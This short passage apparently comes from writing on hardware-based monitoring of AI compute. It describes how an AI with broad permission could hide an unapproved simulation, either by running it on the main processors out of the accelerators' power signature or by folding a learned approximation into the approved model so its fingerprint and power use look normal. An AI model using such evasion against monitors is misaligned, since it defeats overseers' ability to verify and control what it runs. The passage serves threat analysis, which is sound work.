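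If the AI is also allowed to analyse data and run its own programs on the accelerators, the permitted work becomes so broad that a simulation might not look unusual. A small simulation on the main processors would not show up in the accelerators' current. A learned approximation of the simulation inside the approved model would be even harder to catch, because the model would have the right fingerprint and normal power use.
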